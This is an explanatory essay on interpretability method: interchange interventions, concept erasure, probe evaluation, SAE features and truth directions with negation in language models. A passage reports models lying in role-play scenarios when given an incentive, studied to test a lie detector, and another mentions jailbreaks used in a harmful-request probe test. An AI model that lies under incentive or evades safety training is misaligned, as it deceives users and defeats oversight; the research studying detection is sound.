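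| What they swapped | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. (No direction there is completely disconnected, so the second row removes the part that three important attention heads ignore.)

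Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the second row's test also rejects good directions. In the small network, Makelov and colleagues call the third value faithful. But the output weights (0, 2, 1) also cancel mixtures such as (0, −1, 2), so the third value's direction has a disconnected part too. Without that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8 and keeps only 20% of its effect.

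Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The swap changed 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything, and they note that a swap can remove about half of a preference by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components may contribute to an answer, so changing one of them may not change the answer even if it contributes. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues respond that such a direction may only return the other answer, and should be tested on facts it was not trained on.

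The objection to the second row is algebraically convincing, and Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction between the directions in the small network is artificial. The comparison with the whole layer is harder to dismiss. If replacing one direction in a layer changes the output but replacing the entire layer with the source's activations does not, the layer probably doesn't normally deliver that signal. The two groups also agree on most of the facts. Wu and colleagues changed about 70% of answers through the residual stream and 4% through the MLP layer. A researcher who swaps dimension A should therefore use pairs of messages that weren't used to find it, report how many verdicts change, and also swap the whole layer for comparison.

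### Removing at run time and retraining without the dimension

All these interventions leave the system's weights unchanged, so they test whether the system, as trained, relies on the dimension. Retraining without the dimension tests whether a system could learn to do the task another way.

Suppose the filter uses A to sort 90 of the 100 urgent messages correctly. Removing A while the filter runs lowers this to about 50. If the researcher then retrains the output layer without A, the filter may learn to use links and get 90 right again. In that case, the original filter relied on A, but retraining could replace it. Conversely, a filter that ignores A loses nothing when A is removed, but could improve from 50 to 90 if the researcher retrained its output layer to read A.

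Belrose and colleagues classified short biographies by profession using BERT's representations and measured the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised the correct profession. They then erased gender from the representations with LEACE.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| Original classifier after erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| Classifier refitted after erasure | 78.1% | 0.158 |

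The original classifier evidently relied on information that LEACE removed. Refitting restored less than half of the lost accuracy but about two thirds of the gap. One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages for women and men overall but not within each profession, so a new classifier could still find differences to use.

Removing a dimension at run time can also fail to show that the system normally uses it. Makelov and colleagues cite work on language models in which later components that are normally inactive take over when an earlier one is disabled. Performance then drops only slightly because the later components compensate. Measuring the change at the next layer as well as at the output can help detect this compensation.

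If the researcher retrains the system after removing the dimension, the result depends on which layers are retrained. A new output layer can only use what the remaining dimensions already contain, so retraining it alone is close to what conditional probing measures. If the earlier layers can change too, they may rebuild the missing dimension from the input, and the system could do well because it still uses that dimension. The researcher therefore has to probe the retrained layers for the dimension before concluding that the system can do without it.

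## What downstream accuracy shows and what it hides

Many researchers skip the removal test. They add the dimension, retrain the system and report that its accuracy went up. The increase matters to the system's users, but it is weak evidence that the dimension resolved the ambiguity.

### The accuracy of the message filter

Suppose the original filter passes every calm message and flags every urgent one. It correctly classifies 840 calm legitimate messages and 50 urgent scams, so its accuracy is 89%. The table shows what each dimension changes.

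| Filter | All 1,000 | Calm legitimate (840) | Calm scams (60) | Urgent legitimate (50) | Urgent scams (50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 89% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| With A | 93% | 100% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| With B | 94% | 100% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| With both | 98% | 100% | 83% | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy ranks B above A, although B does nothing for the urgent messages. Like conditional information, a change in overall accuracy is a weighted average:

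change = 0.1 × (change on urgent messages) + 0.9 × (change on calm messages).

A improves accuracy on urgent messages by 40 points, which raises overall accuracy by 4 points. B improves accuracy on calm messages by only 5.6 points, but this raises overall accuracy by 5 points. Even a dimension that sorted every urgent message correctly would only match B's overall gain.

The ranking also depends on the mix of messages. If urgent messages made up more than about 12% of the total instead of 10%, A would come out ahead, even though neither dimension had changed. B's lead could easily be luck. Of the 100 messages that only one filter gets right, the filter with B gets 55 and the filter with A gets 45. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven about 37% of the time.

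### Why accuracy and resolution come apart

Accuracy can rise for several reasons unrelated to the ambiguity, and it can stay flat even when the new dimension separates the categories. Researchers can check for signs of most of these cases.

| Accuracy | Possible cause | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rises | The dimension follows a shortcut, such as links | Accuracy is poor on urgent messages where links and fraud disagree |
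| Rises | The dimension helps with other inputs | Accuracy on the confounded group stays the same |
| Rises | The system has more weights to fit | A placebo dimension of the same size brings the same gain |
| Rises | The system had more training or newer data | Retraining the old system in the same way brings the same gain |
| Rises | One training run was lucky | The gain disappears when averaged over several random seeds |
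| Stays flat | Confounded inputs are rare | Accuracy rises on the confounded group |
| Stays flat | Other dimensions already carry the distinction | Removing either source changes little, but removing both lowers accuracy |
| Stays flat | The output layer ignores the dimension | A new output layer on the same representation does better on the group |
| Stays flat | Losses elsewhere cancel the gain | Accuracy rises in some groups and falls in others |

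Even a gain in the right group can come from a shortcut. If A detected only links, the filter would still reach 93%, so the researcher also needs the balanced test data described earlier.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied differences between models that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which of these models a researcher gets may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed.

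The researchers trained 50 image classifiers of the same design, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs differed only in their random seeds. They then tested the classifiers on artificially damaged photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
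| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brighter | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Lower contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Across runs, accuracy on pixelated images varied over twenty times as much as ordinary accuracy, and the two were not significantly correlated. Picking the run with the best ordinary accuracy would therefore not have been a reliable way to find one that handles pixelation well. The small spread on ObjectNet was larger than expected if errors fell at random among the runs (p = 0.002), but the spread on ImageNet was not (p = 0.203).

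D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in ten medical classifiers trained to detect diabetic eye disease, which again differed only in a seed. The models' AUROC varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type. The evidence was weaker in a matching experiment on skin conditions. Accuracy for one skin type varied between runs more than chance would predict (p = 0.03), but the researchers call that result exploratory.

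D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural conflict between the training data and the intended use. Such a conflict can arise when doctors draw on the skin around a lesion they think is cancerous, because the ink may provide information that the lesion doesn't. The most accurate classifier on these images has to use the ink, so every run should have this fault. With underspecification, a model without the fault would score just as well, and some runs may produce one.

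Retraining the message filter several times can help tell these cases apart. One run might learn to use A and another to use links, and both would reach 93%. Overall accuracy would also show little of the instability between runs. If accuracy on urgent messages had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, it would contribute only 1 point of variation to overall accuracy.

### A useful dimension that the output layer underweights

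Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found classifiers that did badly on a confounded group even though their representations contained the dimension they needed. In one of their datasets, Waterbirds, photographs of birds are pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds are on the matching background, so a classifier can do well using the background alone.

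The usual measure for such data is worst-group accuracy. Researchers divide the test images by every combination of label and shortcut, here two kinds of bird and two kinds of background, and report the accuracy of the lowest-scoring group. An ordinary classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%. Another classifier, trained without any images of birds on the wrong background, scored 38.4% with backgrounds and 94% without them. Both classifiers could evidently recognise the birds, but the background often overrode that information.

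The researchers then replaced the network's last layer, which turns the features into a decision, and kept the rest of the network fixed. They fitted the new layer to a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. They did the same for photographs of faces, pairs of sentences and online comments.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Overall before | Overall after |
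| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of bird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between sentences | words such as "never" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | mentions of social groups | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

In all four tasks, accuracy rose for the worst group but fell overall. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would have kept the original classifiers. Overall accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works, so relying less on the shortcut lowers overall accuracy.

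The bird classifier started from a network trained on ImageNet, so its bird features may have come from that earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images, with an easy digit, 0 or 1, on top and a harder image to classify below. When the digit always matched the class of the bottom image in training, the networks relied on the digit and had 0% accuracy on the worst group. In two of three versions of the task, a new output layer could still classify the bottom image well. In the third, where the bottom images were photographs of cars and trucks, it could not do so reliably.

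Last-layer retraining can't supply information that the features lack. On images whose shape suggests one object and whose texture suggests another, an ordinary ImageNet classifier classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examines last-layer retraining on medical data and concludes that it can improve worst-group accuracy while leaving the classifier susceptible to shortcuts.

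An output layer may also neglect a dimension because its values vary too little. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why. The usual training method penalises the squares of the weights. If A varies a tenth as much as another dimension, it needs ten times the weight to change the score by the same amount, and the penalty for that weight is a hundred times as large. In general, after a change to coordinates that are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the penalty is proportional to

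Σ vⱼ² / λⱼ,

where vⱼ is the weight on coordinate j and λⱼ is the variance that this coordinate had originally. The probe therefore prefers directions with a large variance, which may well be shortcuts.

Whitening, which LEACE also uses, removes this preference by making all the variances equal before the probe is fitted. On Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preprocessing and by 23.6 points over scaling each coordinate separately. It also helped with hair colour, but made no significant difference on the pairs of sentences. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier might need them anyway to judge how two sentences relate.

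Whitening is reversible and uses no labels, so it adds no information about the birds. The 13.5-point gain came entirely from making the existing information easier for a penalised probe to use. If adding dimension A brings no gain, it makes sense to check its scale before concluding that it is useless. With few examples, however, some directions have almost no variance, and scaling them up mostly magnifies noise. Holstege and colleagues limit this by using a corrected estimate of the variances.

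### Are sparse autoencoder features useful?

Researchers have also used downstream accuracy to judge whole dictionaries of learned features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using activations from the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the features whose average values differed most between the two categories and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this with logistic regression (with and without first reducing the number of dimensions), nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all trained on the raw activations.

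To measure what the SAE added, the team imagined a practitioner who uses whichever method has the best validation score, and compared the test results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced training data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes would have slightly lowered the average test AUROC. SAE probes gave no average gain with scarce or unbalanced data either. Validation scores are a poor guide when training data is mislabelled or test data is of a new kind, so in those cases the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe again had no general advantage.

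The measured advantage of SAE probes depended heavily on the choice of baseline. SAE probes that used only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the text raised this to 19.6%, while the baselines still used only the last token. The figure dropped to 8.7% when the team let the baselines combine information from all the tokens, so much of the apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

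One of their tasks shows how similar overall accuracy can hide a difference between methods. The dataset CoLA labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a single SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical ones. Many sentences on which the feature disagreed with the label were in fact ungrammatical. The team had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote contradicted 25% of the labels. Judged by the vote, the single feature and a logistic regression on the raw activations were about equally accurate overall. The single feature was much better on the sentences with doubtful labels, so it must have been worse on the others. It probably did better on the doubtful ones partly because a probe with thousands of weights can learn the errors in its training labels much more easily than a single feature can.

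Other features scored well without representing the intended concept. One separated human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops. In that dataset, the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Another feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French. It did not respond to the French phrase, so it represented the English expression rather than the kind of room.

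In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results on one task, detecting users' harmful requests. They added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safety training, and held some kinds back for the test. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous-looking text contained. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on the new kinds. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but did worse than the linear probe on the new data.

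This is good evidence that a linear probe was the better tool for that job, but weaker evidence about the quality of the features. Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and expect that more than one applies. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses, in which case a few features would work badly even with a perfect dictionary. The SAE may have learned the right concepts poorly or missed some of them. A probe that read the SAE's reconstruction of the activations lost 0.048 AUROC on the new data, so the SAE had discarded something relevant. The dictionary may also represent shortcuts just as well as the intended concepts.

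The test also couldn't show the SAE to be much better, since a score of 0.999 leaves little room for improvement. The linear probe had also benefited from the SAE. In an early version of the data, only the harmless examples contained questions. The team discovered this because one of the best SAE features detected question marks, and they corrected the data before making the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can expose such flaws too, so the SAE may not have been essential.

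Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a dictionary of the model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage, so a low score doesn't prove that the features are wrong. A high score doesn't prove that they are right either, especially since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries can score nearly as high.

### How medicine measures what a marker adds

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they judge whether a new blood test adds anything to known risk factors. Many studies report the change in AUROC, which is often very small even when the test is informative.

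Suppose an existing risk score follows a bell curve in patients with a disease and another in those without it, two standard deviations apart. If d is the distance between the curves in standard deviations, then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. The existing score has an AUROC of 0.921. A new marker that separates the patients by one standard deviation has an AUROC of 0.760 on its own. If the two are independent within each group of patients, together they separate the groups by √(2² + 1²) = 2.24 standard deviations, and the AUROC is 0.943. It has risen by only 0.022. But for a patient whose existing score implies a 50% risk, a marker value one standard deviation above the midpoint between the curves raises the risk to 73%, and a value one below lowers it to 27%. That could easily change the treatment.

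AUROC moves so little because it averages over all pairs of a positive and a negative example, and the existing score already ranks most of them correctly. In the message filter, an extreme case, both messages are urgent in only 2,500 of the 110 × 890 = 97,900 pairs of a scam and a legitimate message. Dimension A raises the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.709, and even perfect sorting of the urgent messages would raise it only to 0.743. Dimension B raises it to 0.939, because each calm scam previously tied with 840 legitimate messages.

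The net reclassification index (NRI) is more sensitive. In the version without fixed risk categories, it measures how often a new model moves predictions in the right direction:

NRI = (share of positives that move up − share that move down) + (share of negatives that move down − share that move up).

The NRI can be high even when a model has learned nothing. Suppose a useless dimension makes the filter overconfident, as overfitting often does. The filter used to correctly give calm messages a 6.7% chance of being a scam and urgent ones 50%. Now it gives them 5% and 60%. Among the 110 scams, the probability rises for 50 and falls for 60, which contributes −0.09. Among the 890 legitimate messages, it falls for 840 and rises for 50, which contributes 0.89. The NRI is therefore about 0.80 on a scale from −2 to 2, although the filter ranks the messages exactly as before. Using held-out data would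 not help, since the same thing happens on new messages. The average loss does reveal the problem, rising from 0.418 to 0.424 bits.

Net benefit is a better measure for someone deciding whether to use a model, because it includes the cost of mistakes:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / n.

Here t is the lowest probability of fraud at which the user would block a message. If blocking a legitimate message is a quarter as bad as letting a scam through, t is 0.2. The original filter's net benefit is then equivalent to catching 37.5 scams per 1,000 messages with no false alarms. The overconfident filter flags the same messages, so its net benefit is the same. Adding A raises the figure to 43.75, and adding B raises it to 87.5. Net benefit correctly doesn't increase with the useless dimension, but like accuracy, it is higher with B than with A.

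### Distinctions that improve decisions

Perhaps B is the better choice. If a filter's purpose is to stop scams with few resources, it matters little which confusion a dimension resolves. On this view, a dimension that separates two categories is worth adding only if it improves decisions.

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a precise version of this idea. What an agent currently perceives is often not enough to tell two situations apart. For example, a robot at a junction may need to turn left or right depending on whether it has just passed a lift. The robot could gain a new dimension by remembering the lift, but it would have far too many dimensions if it remembered everything.

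Chrisman (1992), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, had the agent learn a model that predicts what it will perceive, and add distinctions that improve those predictions. McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, proposed splitting a state only when doing so helps the agent predict its return, which is the total of its future rewards with later ones counting less:

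rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … , with γ between 0 and 1.

In McCallum's thesis, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, the agent records the returns that follow each action in a state, separately for each state it could have come from, and calculates a confidence interval for each average. If two intervals for the same action don't overlap, the agent's history affects its return, so the agent splits the state. Chrisman's method could also split a state because the agent observes different things afterwards. McCallum objects that an agent built that way has to represent everything it can perceive, even if its task is simple.

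McCallum's *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* applied a later version, U-Tree, to a simulated driver weaving between trucks on a motorway. U-Tree groups the agent's experiences in a branching tree and tries out extra branches below the current ones. It keeps a branch if the returns differ under a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. The simulated road had more than 21,000 states, and good driving sometimes required remembering three steps. U-Tree needed only 143 internal states and drove better than rules an expert had written in two hours.

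McCallum's test gives good reason to judge distinctions by their consequences, but not by overall accuracy. It compares returns among experiences that the agent currently treats as the same. For the message filter, the test would compare outcomes among the urgent messages, where A makes a large difference and B makes none. B would pass the same test among the calm messages, so both distinctions are worth making, A for urgent messages and B for calm ones.

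The test can also miss useful distinctions. Two features may predict the return only in combination, like the claim and the address in the exclusive-or example, so U-Tree can look several branches ahead. McCallum also points out in his thesis that an agent may need more distinctions to learn the best plan than to carry it out. Suppose two corridors look identical and the right action in both is to keep walking, but one is longer. The agent can walk down either without telling them apart, but it has to learn a separate value for each to choose the shorter one at the entrance. A test based only on differences in the best action would merge them.

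Usefulness also depends on the task and on how bad each kind of mistake is. A corrects a net 40 errors and B corrects 50, so A is the better choice if a mistake about an urgent message is more than 1.25 times as bad as one about a calm message. If that ratio changes after the researcher has discarded A, the filter can't adapt. People who study what a model represents may have no particular decision in mind. For them, a dimension that separates honest from dishonest answers is interesting even if the current system doesn't use it.

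### What to report

A researcher who has added A should first report accuracy on the urgent messages, with separate figures for scams and legitimate messages. The overall score should appear beside those figures, because users will want to know whether adding A reduced accuracy on other messages.

Counting the decisions that changed also helps. A corrects 45 urgent messages and introduces 5 new errors. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about four times in a billion. For this paired comparison, the researcher should retrain the old system with the same data, schedule and random seeds as A. A single pair of runs can differ by chance, so the researcher should repeat the comparison with several seeds and report how much the result varies.

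Worst-group accuracy can reveal failures that the average hides, but it can also miss progress. In the message example, it stays at 0% when the researcher adds only A, because the filter still misses every calm scam. It also stays at 0% with only B, because the filter still flags every urgent legitimate message. Adding both dimensions raises it to 83%. The lowest of several scores also tends to be low partly by chance. If a filter were 90% accurate on each of four groups and the test had 50 messages from each, the worst score would average about 86%. Reporting the score and the number of examples for every group avoids both problems.

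## A worked example: true and false statements with and without "not"

One dimension in a language model's activations is claimed to separate true statements from false ones, whether or not the statements contain the word "not". Several research groups have together put it through most of the tests described so far.

### How "not" exposed the ambiguity

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to classify statements as true or false from a language model's activations. All its training statements were affirmative, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the network on statements with "not", and it failed. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the network had learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

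One such feature is whether the two things named in a statement belong together.

| Statement | True | City and country match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Japan | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | yes | no |

In affirmative statements, truth and matching always coincide, so affirmative training data can't distinguish a truth detector from a match detector. In negated statements, truth and matching are always opposite. When scored on truth, a perfect match detector would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones.

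Another rival explanation is that the dimension tracks how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that the log probability Llama 2 70B gives to a statement about a city correlates with its truth at +0.85 if the statement is affirmative and −0.63 if it is negated. For translations of Spanish words, the correlations were +0.95 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model still rates France as the most probable country, even though that makes the statement false.

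### A model with two directions

Bürger and colleagues model the activations for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average for statements with the same topic and polarity (with or without "not"). The truth value τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues choose the two directions that minimise the formula's squared error over all training statements.

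The product τp is +1 for both statements about Paris and France and −1 for both about Paris and Japan, so its sign indicates whether the city and country match. The activations vary with that match along the direction t_P. Despite its name, t_P does not detect the word "not", because a detector of "not" would give all negated statements the same score, whether true or false.

If every training statement is affirmative, p is always 1 and the formula becomes

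a ≈ μ + τ(t_G + t_P).

Only the sum of the two directions affects the data, so affirmative statements cannot separate them, however many are used. A probe trained on such statements finds the sum, which Bürger and colleagues call the affirmative truth direction.

Suppose t_G and t_P are perpendicular and have lengths 1 and 2. If we leave out μ, each kind of statement has a position in a plane, and its score on an axis is the weighted sum of its two coordinates.

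| Statement | Position | Affirmative axis (1, 2) | General axis (1, 0) | Polarity-sensitive axis (0, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −2 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 2 |

With a threshold at zero, the affirmative axis classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly, while the general axis classifies all four kinds correctly.

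On the affirmative axis, a true negated statement scores |t_G|² − |t_P|², which here is 1 − 4 = −3. The score is negative because t_P is longer than t_G, so the axis ranks negated statements backwards. If the lengths were equal, it couldn't separate them at all, and if t_G were longer, it would rank them correctly, but with a smaller gap than for affirmative statements.

The general direction resolves the ambiguity, since a linear reader can determine truth from it alone. The polarity-sensitive direction only explains why earlier probes failed. By itself, it gives no information about truth in a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, although combining it with a detector of "not" would determine the truth, as in the exclusive-or example.

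### Testing on topics left out of training

Bürger and colleagues tested both directions on Llama 3 8B with statements about six topics, including the symbols of chemical elements and the home countries of inventors. They negated each statement by inserting "not". They then fitted the directions to five topics and tested them on the original and negated statements from the sixth, repeating this for each topic.

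The general direction was highly accurate on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on affirmative statements, but its accuracy on negated ones was near zero, as the model predicts. Classification was easier in this test than it would be in practice, because Bürger and colleagues first subtracted the average activation of the held-out statements, separately for each polarity. This step needs no truth labels, but it does require a balanced collection of statements whose polarity is known.

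A detector for single statements has to find the threshold another way. The paper's detector uses the general direction together with a separate direction for "not", which adjusts the threshold. Its average accuracy on held-out topics was 93.9%, compared with 94.5% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same affirmative and negated statements. Modeling the two directions explicitly gave no advantage on this test, so the ambiguity was resolved mostly by including negated statements in the training set.

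The detector did better than logistic regression on kinds of statement absent from training. On statements joined by "and" or "or", it was 75.1% accurate, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues also had the model play roles, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites, and sorted its replies by hand. The detector classified 95% of the unambiguous replies correctly, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues later gave the detector's accuracy on these scenarios as 93.8%. However, the model mostly lied when the scenario gave it a reason to and was honest when it didn't, so a detector that only picked up the incentive could also have scored well. Only six honest replies came from scenarios with an incentive to lie. The detector got 90% of those right on average, which is encouraging, but six replies are far too few to show whether it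 detects lying or the incentive.

Two directions also seem to be enough to describe these statements. Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations of true and false statements for each topic and found the directions in which these averages varied most. When statements with and without "not" were included, two directions accounted for more than 60% of the variance. Their cosine similarities with t_G and t_P were 0.87 and 0.93. Adding statements with "and" and "or" revealed no significant third direction.

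One truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated statements would span the same plane. Bürger and colleagues prefer t_G and t_P because comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate into true and false only along t_G, as if the model represented them as neither affirmative nor negated.

That description is limited because subtracting the average of a balanced set forces the true and false statements, on average, into exactly opposite directions, whatever the model does. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, used probes with more than two categories, which don't force this result. Averaged over 16 models, their directions for "is true" and "is false" were not exact opposites, and were less opposed with the better-performing probe. Any analysis that only compares true statements with false ones may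 therefore miss some structure related to truth.

### The same test on a smaller model

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) wrote each fact in all four forms and tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts held out from training.

| Axis | Tested on | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affirmative | affirmative statements | 0.981 |
| Affirmative | negated statements | 0.079 |
| General | negated statements | 0.954 |

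The affirmative axis ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards. The directions fitted to affirmative and to negated statements had a cosine similarity of −0.415. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this similarity equals

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²),

so t_P must have been about 1.56 times as long as t_G. In the numerical example, where it is twice as long, the similarity would be −0.6.

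Vicidomini also compared one dimension with two on 45 pairs of affirmative statements. The AUROC was 0.938 with one dimension and 0.931 after adding the next most variable one. These pairs contained no ambiguity for a second dimension to resolve and couldn't have distinguished t_G from t_P, so the result doesn't show that truth needs only one direction.

A search through mixed data without labels would have gone wrong in another way, by finding a direction close to t_P, which fails on half the statements. When Vicidomini combined affirmative and negated pairs, the direction along which the members of a pair differed most had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with t_P and only 0.157 with t_G.

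A permutation test indicated that the affirmative result, an AUROC of 0.938, was not due to chance. The test chose the best layer anew for each of 200 shuffles. The shuffles had an average AUROC of 0.588, and 95% of them scored below 0.664. None reached 0.938, so p = 1/201, or about 0.005. The general direction's score of 0.954 was not tested this way, but a score that high is unlikely to be due to chance.

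In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the trained Llama 3.1 8B with an untrained version that had random weights. They trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58 for the untrained model, compared with 1.0 for the trained one. With only about 50 test statements, chance could easily produce 0.58. The truth direction for these affirmative statements must therefore come from training, but Bao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with negated ones.

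Even a full stop can change the conclusions. Vicidomini read the activations at the last token of each sentence. If the sentence ends with a full stop, that token is the same in the true and false versions, so the probe can only use what the model has carried forward from earlier words. Without a full stop, the last token is the word that makes the statement true or false, such as "star" or "planet" in a statement about the Sun. Two results changed when Vicidomini left it out:

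- Before the first layer had processed anything, the AUROC averaged 0.534 over six models instead of exactly 0.500.
- The average advantage of a probe with access to all the activations over a single axis fell from 0.094 to 0.016.

Someone who had left out the full stops might have concluded that a single direction captures nearly everything a model represents about truth, but much of that apparent simplicity would have come from which word ended each statement.

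### The picture changes from layer to layer

Bürger and colleagues took their activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined all 32 layers of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more than the polarity-sensitive direction, whose share was falling.

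If the directions are roughly perpendicular, these shares are proportional to the directions' squared lengths, so the formula above predicts that an affirmative probe should rank negated statements backwards at layer 7, barely separate them at layer 12, and succeed in later layers. The results largely match these predictions. The affirmative probe's AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, and the probe worked well on them from the middle layers onwards. At layer 12, Bürger and colleagues had found that true and false negated statements did not separate along the affirmative direction.

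Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama 2 13B. They compared two axes separating true from false statements about cities, one for affirmative statements and one for negated statements. The axes pointed in opposite directions in early layers, were perpendicular around layer 11 or 12, and were aligned by layer 15. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model first represents something like a close association between the city and the country in a statement, and later a more abstract concept that fits both kinds of statement.

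The early probes have an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, which fits the matching of city and country much better than it fits polarity. A detector of polarity alone would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these statements, so Poulis and colleagues can't be quite right that the early probes capture the polarity of a sentence. Their broader conclusion, that the two-dimensional picture holds at a particular stage of processing, is convincing. A researcher who had looked only at layer 7 or only at layer 20 would have described the same model differently.

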